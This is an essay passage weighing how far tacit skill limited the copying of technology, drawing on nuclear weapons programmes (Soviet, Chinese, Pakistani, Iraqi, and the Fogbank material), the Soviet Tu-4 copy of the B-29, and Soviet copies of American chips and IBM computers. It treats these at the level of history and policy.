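Dennis sees the failure of Livermore's first two bombs as a sign of how hard it was for able people to build a weapon without the necessary tacit knowledge. But Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and both bombs used a different nuclear material. New designs often fail, even when experienced people make them. Other countries' first tests support this explanation. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell in 1996, all of them had succeeded, including those by teams with much less information than Livermore had. Those teams had mostly chosen cautious designs and spent years preparing, whereas Livermore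 tested after about six months and did not face the threat of punishment that Beria posed to the Soviet team.

The success of those first tests counts against the strongest version of the argument, that nobody can build a working bomb without learning from someone who has built one. It counts less against the claim that missing skill slows the work, because a team can find many of its mistakes in trials without nuclear material, and the tests show only the final result.

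Pakistan may be a better example of copying. American officials have said that China gave it the detailed design of a bomb China had tested successfully in 1966, and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master the technique. One official said that having a recipe doesn't mean the first cake will turn out well. Dennis cites news reports that in 1982 China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs, and thinks this did very little to speed up the programme.

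If all of that is true, Pakistan had a proven design and the material for it, and was still slow. This would be the strongest evidence in these cases that documents are not enough, but it is also the least reliable, because it comes from officials and journalists describing a secret programme. Outsiders do not know exactly what China handed over, or how urgently Pakistan wanted a finished weapon at each stage.

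### The hydrogen bomb

The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen test, and most of the countries that followed were quicker. By MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, the Soviet Union took four years, Britain five and China three, while France took eight. The two suggest that tacit knowledge matters less at this step, partly because the designers they interviewed were more confident that theory covered it.

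The dates alone only weakly support this. Each country had a laboratory, trained staff and a supply of fissile material by the time it started on the hydrogen bomb, so it should have moved faster even if skill mattered as much as before. The American figure includes several years of low priority, since President Truman announced the decision to go ahead only in early 1950. The Soviet figure depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation interview that the 1953 device was of a different type from the one the Americans had tested the year before, and much less powerful. The Soviet Union tested an equivalent of the American device in November 1955, six years after its first atomic bomb.

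### How much time the spies saved

After the Soviet Union collapsed, some former intelligence officers claimed that spies deserved the main credit for its bomb. Khariton and Smirnov (1993) rejected this claim in *The Khariton version*. The dispute gave Khariton a reason to stress his colleagues' work, which may have influenced his remark about having to repeat all the experiments. But he openly acknowledged the copying, telling a Russian newspaper in 1992 that the first Soviet bomb was a replica of the American one. Carr also quotes him as saying that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs.

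Others have estimated how much time the Soviets saved. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet work by one to two years, according to a newspaper report headed *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY*. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) mentioned estimates of about two years for all the Western informants combined. Shamberg found several publications that credited the American design with saving a year. The Carnegie Corporation (1995) reported Holloway's view that stolen secrets saved months or even years. These are all judgements about what would have happened otherwise, and none comes with a calculation.

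They can be reconciled with Khariton's account, because a team can repeat every successful experiment and still save time by skipping the unsuccessful ones. In 1944 Los Alamos discovered that plutonium made in reactors would not work in the simpler bomb it had planned, and had to reorganise around a harder design. Fuchs reported the problem to Moscow before Soviet scientists had any plutonium of their own to examine. This explicit knowledge was very useful because one sentence could keep a laboratory from working on the wrong design.

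If the documents saved one to two years, the Soviet project would have taken five or six years without them, so they shortened it by between a fifth and a third. A single find of uranium may have saved a similar amount of time. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague went to Germany to look for uranium and found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov estimated that it saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

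## The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

If every new nuclear state has had to recreate much of the skill behind the bomb, the world could also lose that skill. Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995) made this argument to newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, around the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima. They were challenging the common view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. A group of prominent American defence scholars had compared the discovery of these weapons to that of fire, and concluded that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished".

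In their longer academic version, MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this view as far as explicit knowledge is concerned. The American government published an official history of its bomb project in 1945, and students have since drafted roughly feasible designs from public sources. Nobody could now destroy every copy of this material. Their argument is about what the documents leave out:

1. Building a working nuclear weapon takes skill that nobody has fully put into words.
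2. People acquire this skill by doing the work alongside those who already have it, so it dies out if one generation does not pass it on.
3. After a long enough pause, perhaps two generations, the surviving drawings, files and weapons would therefore not be enough, and a state that wanted the bomb would have to reinvent it.

The conclusion is weaker than the word "uninvented" suggests, because people can reinvent things. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the Stone Age skill of making flint tools, though nobody can check whether their methods match those of the original toolmakers. MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped only that reinvention would be slow. If it took years, and the world had open borders and good intelligence agencies, other countries might notice the attempt before it succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi took no position on whether disarmament would be desirable.

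Their historical evidence begins with the growth of Los Alamos from a planned few dozen people to thousands. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join, because building the bomb would be "easy and obvious" once there was enough plutonium. But some of the growth had little to do with tacit skill. For example, the laboratory took on the job of purifying plutonium, and it had to redesign the plutonium bomb in 1944 because of a newly discovered fact.

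They also point out that every later programme seems to have taken longer than the American one, including the Soviet and British attempts to copy it. China took about nine years, from 1955 to 1964, apparently without anyone who had designed a weapon elsewhere. Chinese scientists remembered the visiting Soviet designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the Soviet designers went home in 1960, they left some useful data that had been shredded but was still legible. As with the Soviet project, nobody knows how much of the nine years was spent producing fissile material.

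### Designers' judgement

The rest of the evidence comes from the interviews with members of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s American designers had some of the fastest computers in the world and used programs of up to a million lines, which they called codes. The designers said that these programs had not replaced judgement, because even the best ones left out important physics. According to one designer, the programs accounted for 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 percent.

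The laboratories therefore corrected their programs against nuclear tests. They would not use a new program until it could reproduce the results of earlier tests, and they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured explosive force came within 25 percent of it. Even a correct prediction could mislead them, because a test mostly measured the combined result of many fast processes. Two different models could both match that result, and one might fail badly on the next design. Designers had to judge which parts of a program they could trust in a particular case.

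They thought this judgement took a long time to acquire. A newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, while another put the late-1980s figure at about seventy. One designer had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook, but could not because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

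The factories relied on judgement too. Parts often arrived with small nicks and scratches, and throwing them all away would have cost too much. Each month in the late 1980s, designers at Livermore dealt with 150 to 200 queries for each type of weapon about whether such defects mattered.

Many of the designers opposed a test ban, so the laboratories' computer specialists, who had the most reason to defend the programs, are better witnesses on this point. None of the specialists interviewed argued that the programs were enough, and some gave good reasons for thinking they were not.

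A more serious problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, advanced weapons, in which small changes can greatly affect performance. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that simpler weapons are less sensitive to such changes. A state that resumed building nuclear weapons after fifty years would probably start with a simple one. The interviews are therefore much better evidence that it could not quickly rebuild a modern arsenal than that it could not build a bomb at all.

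### Iraq and the equipment anyone can buy

MacKenzie and Spinardi caution against overstating their conclusion. Even after a long pause, people would know that nuclear weapons work, so they would be less likely to give up after early failures. Other industries, such as civilian nuclear power, explosives and electronics, would also preserve some of the skill. South Africa's foreign partners in nuclear power made its engineers more competent, though they did not directly help its weapons programme.

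The remaining reason is that there might be an easier route. Every well-documented programme since the war intended its first bomb as a step towards a larger arsenal, and had spent so much on fissile material that it could afford careful design work. A group that obtained the material illegally might settle for a crude and unreliable weapon. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, who had designed weapons at Los Alamos, argued that this was feasible. He later co-authored a more cautious analysis, which placed more weight on experience with the materials. Nobody is known to have tried this route, and MacKenzie and Spinardi say they cannot rule it out.

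A determined government could also buy black boxes to replace some of the skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi use Iraq to test how well this would work. The Iraqi programme began in the mid-1970s and had plenty of money, a fairly large technical workforce and high priority. Its staff searched the published literature thoroughly, obtained relevant computer programs, and bought specialised equipment from companies in at least seven countries. Yet Iraq had no bomb when international inspectors arrived in 1991 after the Gulf War. The inspectors found at least five designs, each better than the one before, but an American weapons designer, David Dorn, judged all of them primitive. One inspector suggested that the weapon the Iraqis had in mind might go off if it fell from a desk.

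MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of Iraq's slow progress to a shortage of skilled people, but Iraq had other problems. In 1981 an Israeli air raid disabled the reactor that may have been its intended source of plutonium, so it had to enrich uranium instead, which was harder. Dennis notes that Iraq used a method from the Second World War, when the United States had needed more than a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb with it. He thinks Iraq might have built one weapon eventually, but never many. Even with a perfect design, Iraq would have had to wait for the uranium. A shortage of skilled people can also mean that a country has too few engineers with an ordinary education, which is different from a lack of tacit knowledge.

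Libya would have been a cleaner test. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised it a complete system for making nuclear weapons, and Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it. But the full system seems never to have arrived, so his doubt remains untested.

### Three physicists and a library

The American government had already tested how far beginners could get with public knowledge. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes the Nth Country Experiment, which began at Livermore in 1964 and was named for the unknown number of countries that might eventually get the bomb. The laboratory chose three young physicists with doctorates because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from unclassified sources.

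The physicists began in the university library. When they wanted to run a test, they sent a written description through an intermediary to experienced bomb designers, whose names they never learned. The designers calculated what would have happened and sent back the answer. After three years of part-time work, the physicists submitted a design. A weapons designer eventually told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb's.

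This challenges the claim that even designing a bomb requires long training. Interviewees had told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a designer needed ten years, but these beginners produced a plausible design in three years of part-time work. Like any future reinventor, they had the advantage of knowing from the start that a bomb was possible.

But nobody built the bomb the three physicists designed. In the American, Soviet and British projects, much of the trouble came in making the parts, which the physicists never had to do. People with years of experience also gave them reliable answers about their proposed tests. A country working alone would have to build the test equipment, run the experiments and work out why some had failed. Even the verdict on the design depended on an expert's judgement, because there was no explosion to measure. Nautilus concludes that fissile material, rather than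 scientific know-how, was the limiting factor. That goes further than the experiment allows, because the physicists neither produced fissile material nor made a weapon from it.

### Whether the skill would disappear everywhere

The sociologist Benjamin Sims objected in 2007 that the skill is spread across many specialities and changes over time instead of vanishing. The evidence in MacKenzie and Spinardi's own chapter partly supports him. Weapons work draws on metallurgists, machinists, electrical engineers and explosives specialists, many of whom could find related work elsewhere, so some of this skill would survive the death of the last fifty designers. But because a weapon needs many different skills, losing any one of them can hold up the work, even if the rest survive.

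Dennis calls missing skill a "show slower", not a "show stopper". He suggests that governments could use the delay for diplomacy and could try to prolong it by disrupting how a weapons programme learns. He mentions reports that Iran had brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers. If a state can hire a teacher, a pause in its own work will do little to uninvent nuclear weapons. For that, the skill would have to disappear almost everywhere at roughly the same time.

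Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, keeps much of the original idea but treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. He thinks no process can guarantee that a country will never rearm, and that a state willing to accept any cost and delay could probably rearm. But a country that takes its warheads apart and keeps the pieces could do so quickly, while one that closes its factories and lets its specialists go would find it much harder. Civilian reactors would also make rearming easier.

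In Ritchie's view, a nuclear arsenal depends on a system of factories, materials, skilled staff, institutions and political support. The system will not last unless a government keeps paying for it, recruiting people and persuading politicians that it is worth having. Unmaking it would mean letting the connections between these parts break down. Tacit knowledge would be one of the losses. MacKenzie and Spinardi had similarly written that, besides the loss of tacit knowledge, disarmament would need control over fissile material and governments that no longer wanted the bomb.

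This version is easier to defend, but it gives tacit knowledge a smaller role. If a country disarmed, demolished its plants and stopped wanting nuclear weapons, it would be very hard to tell how much of its later restraint was due to lost skill.

### Fogbank

The United States has lost and recovered one small part of this skill. Fogbank is a classified material used in some American warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. The country made it in the 1980s, then stopped and dismantled almost all of the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after American warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and found that it needed more Fogbank. The GAO, the government's audit office, reported in *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension* (2009) that the agency had kept few records of how to make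 the material and that almost everyone who knew how had retired or left.

The NNSA recognised the risk and planned to build a new plant, practise in a small pilot plant that had survived, and look for a substitute. It ran the pilot plant until 2003, then moved the money to other warheads, though it paid for some further work from 2004. That work showed that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality. The agency gave up on a substitute early, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having done so before. It had warned against this assumption in its own review of an earlier warhead programme.

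The new plant opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the final batches had problems. An emergency effort named Code Blue did not fix them in time, so the first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008 instead of September 2007. These problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix Fogbank production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining the skills of technicians who had no warheads to assemble.

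In August 2009 the NNSA denied that it had lost any knowledge. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it attributed its problems to the normal difficulty of starting up a complex process, though it admitted that retirements had made this harder. It added that the new material was at least as good as the old. The agency had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but Los Alamos, one of the laboratories it oversees, published an article in its own journal that year titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained".

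According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, the article explained the Fogbank trouble in terms of an impurity. If the original workers had depended on an impurity without realising it, this would be what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge, and better records might not have preserved it. But the group campaigns against nuclear weapons, and it complains that others had used the trouble to argue for designing new warheads. In its view, the agency only had to give the problem enough attention.

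The dates suggest that lost skill caused less of the delay than people usually assume. The NNSA had allowed two years to relearn the process once the plant opened. The plant opened in about spring 2006, and the agency says it had been producing Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, so the relearning took about as long as planned. The GAO notes that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead. It blames an unrealistic construction schedule, a dispute over safety rules and a programme manager with no authority over the building work.

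Fogbank therefore supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that a country can lose the ability to make something it has made before. It gives much less support to the idea that recovering the ability would take a very long time. But the gap in production had lasted well under two generations, and the United States still had a pilot plant, a working weapons industry and old warheads containing the original material. The NNSA avoided a similar problem with another weapon, the B61 bomb, by reusing a material from bombs it was taking apart. A country that had disarmed decades earlier would have none of these advantages.

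### Keeping the skill without testing

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought this could lead to an accidental uninvention, in which a country kept its weapons while the people who had tested them retired and died. The designers who replaced them would have to decide whether an ageing warhead still worked without ever having seen one explode. A designer who was 30 when testing stopped would be 64 in 2026.

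An earlier pause gave some grounds for worry. The United States stopped testing for three years from 1958, and designers who remembered that period said people came to trust their programs too much, especially as senior colleagues left. When testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. In 1993, 22 current and retired members of Los Alamos met to discuss its future. One feared there would be "no shortage of people" willing to certify untested weapons, and suggested that if tests were impossible, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons.

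Since then the laboratories have relied more on simulation. In 2000 Los Alamos could not establish from its computer models whether a substitute for Fogbank would work the same way. By 2007, according to the GAO, the models had improved enough to make the laboratory more confident in its analysis. This fits Sims's view that the skill changes rather than vanishes. But it also fits the experience of 1958 to 1961, when confidence in the programs rose too, and only a nuclear test could show which comparison is right.

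Manufacturing skill is easier to observe, and American warhead factories were still having trouble in 2025 and 2026, though they were producing warheads. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog Finds Issues with Program Management of Nuclear Warheads* reported that one modified submarine warhead had been in production since 2022 and was due to be finished in September 2026. But GAO's *Action Needed to Address the W80-4 Warhead Program's Schedule Constraints* (2020) had listed the need to restart dormant production among the risks to a new cruise missile's warhead. The magazine also reported that a supplier of explosive material for the same missile was planning to end production permanently. If the supplier's staff move on before anyone replaces them, the NNSA could lose the knowledge of how to make the material, as it did with Fogbank.

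The larger delays were in construction. GAO's *Assessments of NNSA Major Projects* (2026) counted 28 major projects with an estimated total cost of more than $30 billion. For those with approved budgets and schedules, combined cost overruns grew from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion by June 2025, and combined delays grew from 9 years to 30. A uranium plant was six years late, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026). Although the GAO had recommended one in 2020, the NNSA still lacked a single master schedule for its plutonium work, which includes making pits, the plutonium cores of warheads.

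A country that has never given up nuclear weapons was therefore finding it slow and expensive to rebuild the industry that makes them. Lost skill may be part of the reason, but late construction and the lack of a schedule would have caused delays even if every experienced worker had stayed.

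## Soviet copies of an American bomber, American chips and IBM computers

Soviet engineers also copied American technology from finished products, which they could take apart and measure. They copied a heavy bomber in less than two years. In the 1960s they began copying American chips and the design of IBM's computers. They got both to work, but by the late 1980s Soviet computers were further behind American ones than they had been in the mid-1970s.

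### The Tu-4 bomber

The B-29 was the most advanced American bomber of the Second World War, with pressurised cabins and guns that the crew aimed by remote control. The United States refused to supply any to the Soviet Union, then its ally. In 1944, three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet government kept them. Soviet engineers also salvaged parts from a fourth, which had crashed.

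On 22 June 1945 Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to produce an exact copy of the B-29, later named the Tu-4. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), the first one left the factory on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May, just under 23 months after the order. Tupolev had not wanted the job. He was designing his own bomber, which he thought could fly further and carry more than the B-29, though it was behind schedule and lacked essential navigation equipment.

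Much of what historians know about the work comes from Leonid Kerber, a radio specialist in Tupolev's bureau. His memoir is the main source for Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R.* The engineers took one B-29 apart, kept another intact for reference and went on flying the third. They measured, photographed and labelled about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draftsmen made 40,000 detailed drawings. Tupolev had help from 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and research institutes. Each ministry appointed an official who had to explain late or faulty parts to Beria, who was also overseeing the atomic bomb.

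American manufacturers worked in inches, and Soviet mills could not roll aluminium sheet to the standard thickness of the B-29's skin, a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres). Soviet engineers therefore worked out how strong each part had to be and chose a Soviet sheet that was slightly thicker or thinner. The finished aircraft weighed only about one percent more than the original. The engineers also had to analyse the composition of unfamiliar materials, such as plastics and synthetic fabrics.

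Where copying was too hard, the Soviet team used something else. Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years, so the Tu-4 used a Soviet engine developed from them instead of a copy of the B-29's. No Soviet factory could make tyres large enough for the bomber, so agents bought them on the war-surplus market in the West. The team also copied some trivial details, including the interior paint and a repair patch on the fuselage. Kerber said they did this to keep the secret police from accusing them of ignoring Stalin's order.

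Early Tu-4s had overheating engines, runaway propellers and landing gear that failed to extend. These faults are weak evidence of bad copying, because early B-29s had some of them too. The director of the Tupolev Museum joked that "our engines caught on fire as well as the American ones", as CBS News reported in *'Piece By Piece'*.

The Tu-4 became fully operational in 1948 and 1949, four or five years after the B-29's first raid. It gave the Soviet Union an aircraft that could carry an atomic bomb, and a Tu-4 dropped one in a test in October 1951. But it could have reached New York or Chicago only on a one-way mission, and jets were making it obsolete. Archive figures reproduced by the website Nuclear Companion suggest that about 85 percent of the roughly 1,300 Tu-4s left the factories between 1950 and 1952, though other estimates of the total are much lower. In 1953 the main factory began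 making a jet bomber instead.

The copy worked partly because engineers could measure most of what mattered in an aircraft. Soviet industry also already had much of the skill it needed. It had built large bombers in the 1930s and enormous numbers of simpler aircraft during the war, so its engineers could usually work around a part they could not reproduce.

### The chip that Malin brought home

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines several transistors and other components on one piece of semiconductor. In 1962, Texas Instruments began mass-producing its SN51 series, among the first chips on sale in the United States. The company used the planar process, in which engineers draw the circuit as a set of patterns and transfer them one by one to the surface of a silicon wafer through photographic and chemical steps.

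Chris Miller's popular history *Chip War*, quoted in CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits*, tells a well-known story about this chip. A Soviet engineer, Boris Malin, came home from a year of study in Pennsylvania with an SN-51 in his luggage. Alexander Shokin, who ran the Soviet electronics industry, looked at it through a microscope and ordered Malin and other engineers to copy it exactly within three months.

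Malin led the work at NII-35, a research institute later renamed Pulsar. His team opened the chips' cases, copied the pattern of transistors and resistors, and examined the structure of the working regions under a microscope. They could draw the circuit this way, but making it in quantity took more than 300 operations, all of which they had to learn from scratch. Pilot production alone took about 250 people three years, from 1962 to 1965. A plant at Fryazino, near Moscow, began preparing for production in 1967 but didn't really start until 1969. By 1970 other Soviet factories were making a much more useful type of chip, though Fryazino went on producing the old one until 1991.

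The team could not see through the microscope how pure the original silicon and chemicals had been, or how the Americans had set their equipment. Some settings leave traces, such as how deep an added impurity has spread into the silicon. But a hotter furnace for a shorter time can produce the same depth as a cooler one for longer, so engineers cannot tell from the depth alone which combination the manufacturer used. The team also could not learn from a working chip how many others Texas Instruments had thrown away. A factory depends on its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and a process that can make one working chip may have too low a yield for mass production.

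Texas Instruments could have written down some of this, such as its furnace temperatures, and a stolen process manual might have saved Malin's team many trials. The operators' ability to notice and correct a drifting process would have been harder to steal. Malin's year of study in Pennsylvania was probably useful, but it was not the same as working on the production line.

A lack of skill also can't explain all of the seven-year gap between American and Soviet mass production. The Micron plant outside Moscow released its own chip in 1965, using the planar process developed at NII-35. The process was therefore ready for a factory about four years before Fryazino was producing in large numbers, which suggests that much of the later delay came from slow investment or organisation.

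### Building an industry at Zelenograd

Micron was part of a centre for microelectronics at Zelenograd, which the government founded by decree in August 1962. Malashevich and Malashevich, one of whom worked for Angstrem, another chip plant there, describe the centre in *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*. It had its own institutes for special materials and manufacturing equipment because the United States and its allies, through a committee known as COCOM, restricted sales of these and of chips to the Soviet Union. Soviet intelligence obtained samples, but only enough "to look and feel". Engineers sometimes copied them, but could not duplicate them exactly because their materials, processes and equipment were different.

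By 1966 the centre was producing fifteen special materials and twenty types of manufacturing equipment, and by the start of 1971 it employed 12,800 people. The chipmakers had to create many of their own suppliers, whereas Tupolev could assign the parts of the B-29 to existing factories.

Personal contact did help in places. Shokin had sent specialists to the United States in 1959 to study the planar process. Some writers also credit Zelenograd to two American engineers who had moved to the Soviet bloc. One of them, Alfred Sarant, ran a design bureau in Leningrad under the name Filipp Staros. The Malasheviches reject this, arguing that Sarant can't have brought much knowledge of chips with him because he had stopped working as an electrical engineer in 1946, before anyone had made a transistor. But they also quote the first director of one Zelenograd institute, who recalled that Staros's bureau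 trained his specialists and gave him four machines for depositing thin films. Waiting for Zelenograd to build its own machines would have delayed him by two or three years. Staros passed on skill and equipment that his bureau had developed in Leningrad.

The Malasheviches estimate that the centre was zero to three years behind the best foreign chips from 1964 to 1980. Their best evidence is memory chips. Intel brought out a 4-kilobit chip in 1974 and Angstrem followed in 1975. Both companies had 64-kilobit chips in 1979. But these dates are for new products, and the Malasheviches admit that Soviet production volumes were far behind. Because the country had too few ordinary chip factories, Zelenograd's experimental plants had to take on mass production, which left them little room to try new processes. The Malasheviches think this helped cause the growing lag after about 1980.

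### Computers that could run IBM's programs

In the mid-1960s, Soviet factories were making many kinds of computer that could not run each other's programs. IBM had announced the System/360 in 1964, a family of small and large machines that could all run the same programs. In January 1967, a Soviet commission recommended building a family of computers to the same design. The Soviet family became known as the ES (Unified System), or Ryad.

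Victor Przhijalkovskiy, an engineer who became the project's chief designer in 1977, describes it in his memoir, *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. The commission chose IBM's design mainly because it hoped to use IBM's software. Its chairman, A. A. Dorodnitsyn, told officials in 1969 that Soviet software was about where American software had been in 1960.

The ES was a much looser copy than the Tu-4. Its designers adopted the System/360's instructions, the basic commands from which programs are built, but mostly designed their own circuits to carry them out. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) found that no ES computer exactly matched any IBM model. Soviet components were too different for IBM's detailed circuit designs to be directly useful. The CIA also judged that IBM's technical documents, some public and some not, had helped more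 than studying IBM machines.

In 1969 Bashir Rameev, a deputy chief designer, proposed switching to a design made by the British company ICL and the German company Siemens. Some machines of that design were already in the Soviet Union, and the companies were willing to help Soviet engineers build their own. The leadership gave up this help and kept IBM's design, which had more software and on which the project had already done a lot of work, and Rameev left.

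The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) reported that series production of the ES, planned for 1970, was at least three years behind schedule. It estimated that Soviet officials had hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975. By Przhijalkovskiy's count, Soviet and Bulgarian factories made a total of 1,025 from 1970 to 1975. The smallest Soviet model cost almost twice as much as an older Soviet computer of similar power. The project did not seem to lack effort, since it reportedly involved 300,000 people across the Soviet bloc, more than the entire American computer industry employed in 1972.

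Przhijalkovskiy blames components for much of the trouble. The chemical industry could not reliably supply the plastic that sealed the chips' cases, so many chips failed, especially in cabinets cooled by fans. Designing a computer took at least three years, by which time its main components were out of date. The first model used only eight types of chip, and its design could not use the twenty more types that were available by the time factories began making it.

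The Polish ES-1032 computer came close to being a controlled test of how much the chips mattered. It was developed outside the main programme and used the same general design as the Soviet models, but with chips from Texas Instruments. Its processor, memory and channels (the circuits that exchange data with other equipment) fitted into one cabinet, where comparable Soviet models needed three. It also used less electricity. The Soviet version of those chips performed half as well and lacked the more complex types. Przhijalkovskiy concludes that only the quality of the components could explain the difference, which is slightly too strong because the Polish designers also broke project rules on the size of circuit boards and used a newer kind of memory. Still, the ES-1032 shows that engineers in the Soviet bloc could build a good IBM-compatible computer when they had good parts.

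### What the copied design gained in software

Before the ES, Soviet users had to write much of their own software, and it was often useless to anyone else. Buyers of ES machines got operating systems and translators for programming languages such as Fortran and Cobol, and they could use many programs written for IBM computers. According to Przhijalkovskiy, ES machines made up about 72 percent of Soviet computers by 1979. Many government users ran IBM's own operating systems. Kuzminskiy notes that Soviet enterprises had failed to get a licence for IBM's operating system in 1967, but anyone with a copy and a compatible machine could run it.

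Compatibility was imperfect at first. The CIA reported that Hungarians had tried and failed to run an IBM program on the smallest Soviet model, while the East German ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system without problems. Compatibility remained useful after the Soviet Union collapsed, when about 1,500 users replaced their ES computers with second-hand IBM machines, by Przhijalkovskiy's estimate.

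### Estimates of the Soviet lag

The estimates vary widely, partly because they compare different things.

| Period | What was compared | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Software | About 9 years | Dorodnitsyn, in Przhijalkovskiy |
| 1964–1980 | New chips from Zelenograd | 0 to 3 years | Malashevich and Malashevich |
| Mid-1970s | General-purpose computers | About 7 years | CIA |
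| Late 1980s | General-purpose computers | About 15 years (forecast made in 1980) | CIA |
| Late 1980s | Computers used by physicists | About 20 years | Chan |

*Fallen Behind* (Chan, 2015), an essay on why Soviet technology declined, gives the largest estimate of the Soviet lag in computing. The estimate rests on a journalist's report that Soviet physicists were using the equivalent of a machine their American colleagues had used twenty years earlier, which may not be typical of Soviet computing. The essay also reports that the Soviet Union had only 10,000 large and medium-sized computers in 1986. That is hard to reconcile with Przhijalkovskiy's count of more than 11,000 ES machines built by 1985, even allowing for exports.

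The low figures for chips are compatible with the higher ones for computers, because Zelenograd could produce an advanced chip soon after Intel, but a computer manufacturer needed large numbers of reliable chips of many types. Both memoirs may be somewhat self-serving, since a chipmaker had reason to emphasize the early samples and a computer designer had reason to blame the chips.

### Copying something that keeps improving

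If the number of transistors on a chip of a given size doubles every two years and a copier needs four years to reproduce a chip, even a perfect copy will have only a quarter as many transistors as the leader's newest chips of that size. In general, if a copy takes T years and density doubles every D years, the copier is behind by a factor of 2^(T/D). With a two-year doubling time, the seven years between mass production of the SN51 series and of its Soviet copy would mean a factor of about 11.

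The copier then falls further behind until its next copy is ready. If it starts that copy only after finishing the previous one, its best chip will be eight years old by the time the new one works, and the leader will be ahead by a factor of 16. Copying several generations at once could avoid this but would require more engineers.

Bombers improved more slowly. If some measure of their performance doubled every ten years, the leader would be only about a third ahead after four years. Aircraft actually improved in jumps, and the jump to jets came soon after the Tu-4 entered service, but in 1949 a copy of a 1944 bomber could still be useful.

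If every copy had taken four years, the Soviet Union would have stayed four years behind. But its lag in computers seems to have at least doubled between the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, so copying must have become slower.

Przhijalkovskiy's account of large-scale chips, which put far more circuitry on each piece of silicon, supports this. Amdahl in the United States and Fujitsu in Japan used them in computers from 1976. The first experimental ES computer with such chips appeared only in 1988, and the factory chosen to produce it refused, saying it lacked money and equipment.

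### Other explanations for the lag

Export controls are an obvious possible explanation for the gap. The Malasheviches say the controls forced Soviet industry to make everything for itself. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, argue that Soviet failings mattered more, and report that earlier studies found little evidence that the controls had a large effect. The United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them again about ten years later, but the gap never closed. This suggests that the controls were not the main cause, though even in the 1970s the Soviet Union could not freely buy the best chipmaking equipment. Chan quotes a 1986 American intelligence estimate that Soviet output of large-scale chips would have fallen by more than 90 percent without Western technology. If so, a lot of Western technology was getting past the controls,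 and tighter ones might have hurt Soviet industry more.

Others blame the decision to copy itself. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the Soviet decision to copy the System/360 a great American victory. Chan argues that it pushed aside a promising line of Soviet computers and left the country permanently chasing Western technology. The CIA warned in 1980 that staying compatible with IBM would tie Soviet designers to IBM's future products.

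But Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi also built IBM-compatible computers, and Amdahl and Fujitsu were using large-scale chips before IBM was. Copying IBM's design did not make them fall behind. Soviet engineers also kept designing an original supercomputer, the Elbrus, and its later models were delayed too. A purely Soviet family of computers would have needed the same chips from the same factories and had less software.

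Poor materials clearly mattered, but making good ones takes skill, as with plutonium and uranium, and the Soviet chemical industry may have lacked it. Przhijalkovskiy suspects that the industry may simply not have been interested.

His suspicion fits Chan's account of Soviet incentives. Managers earned bonuses for the value of their total output, and a factory that improved its methods got a higher target the next year. Chip factories resisted making large-scale chips for computers because they would have had to make hundreds of types in small batches at no profit. The armed forces made matters worse by insisting that every ES computer withstand heavy shocks, although they bought no more than a fifth of the machines.

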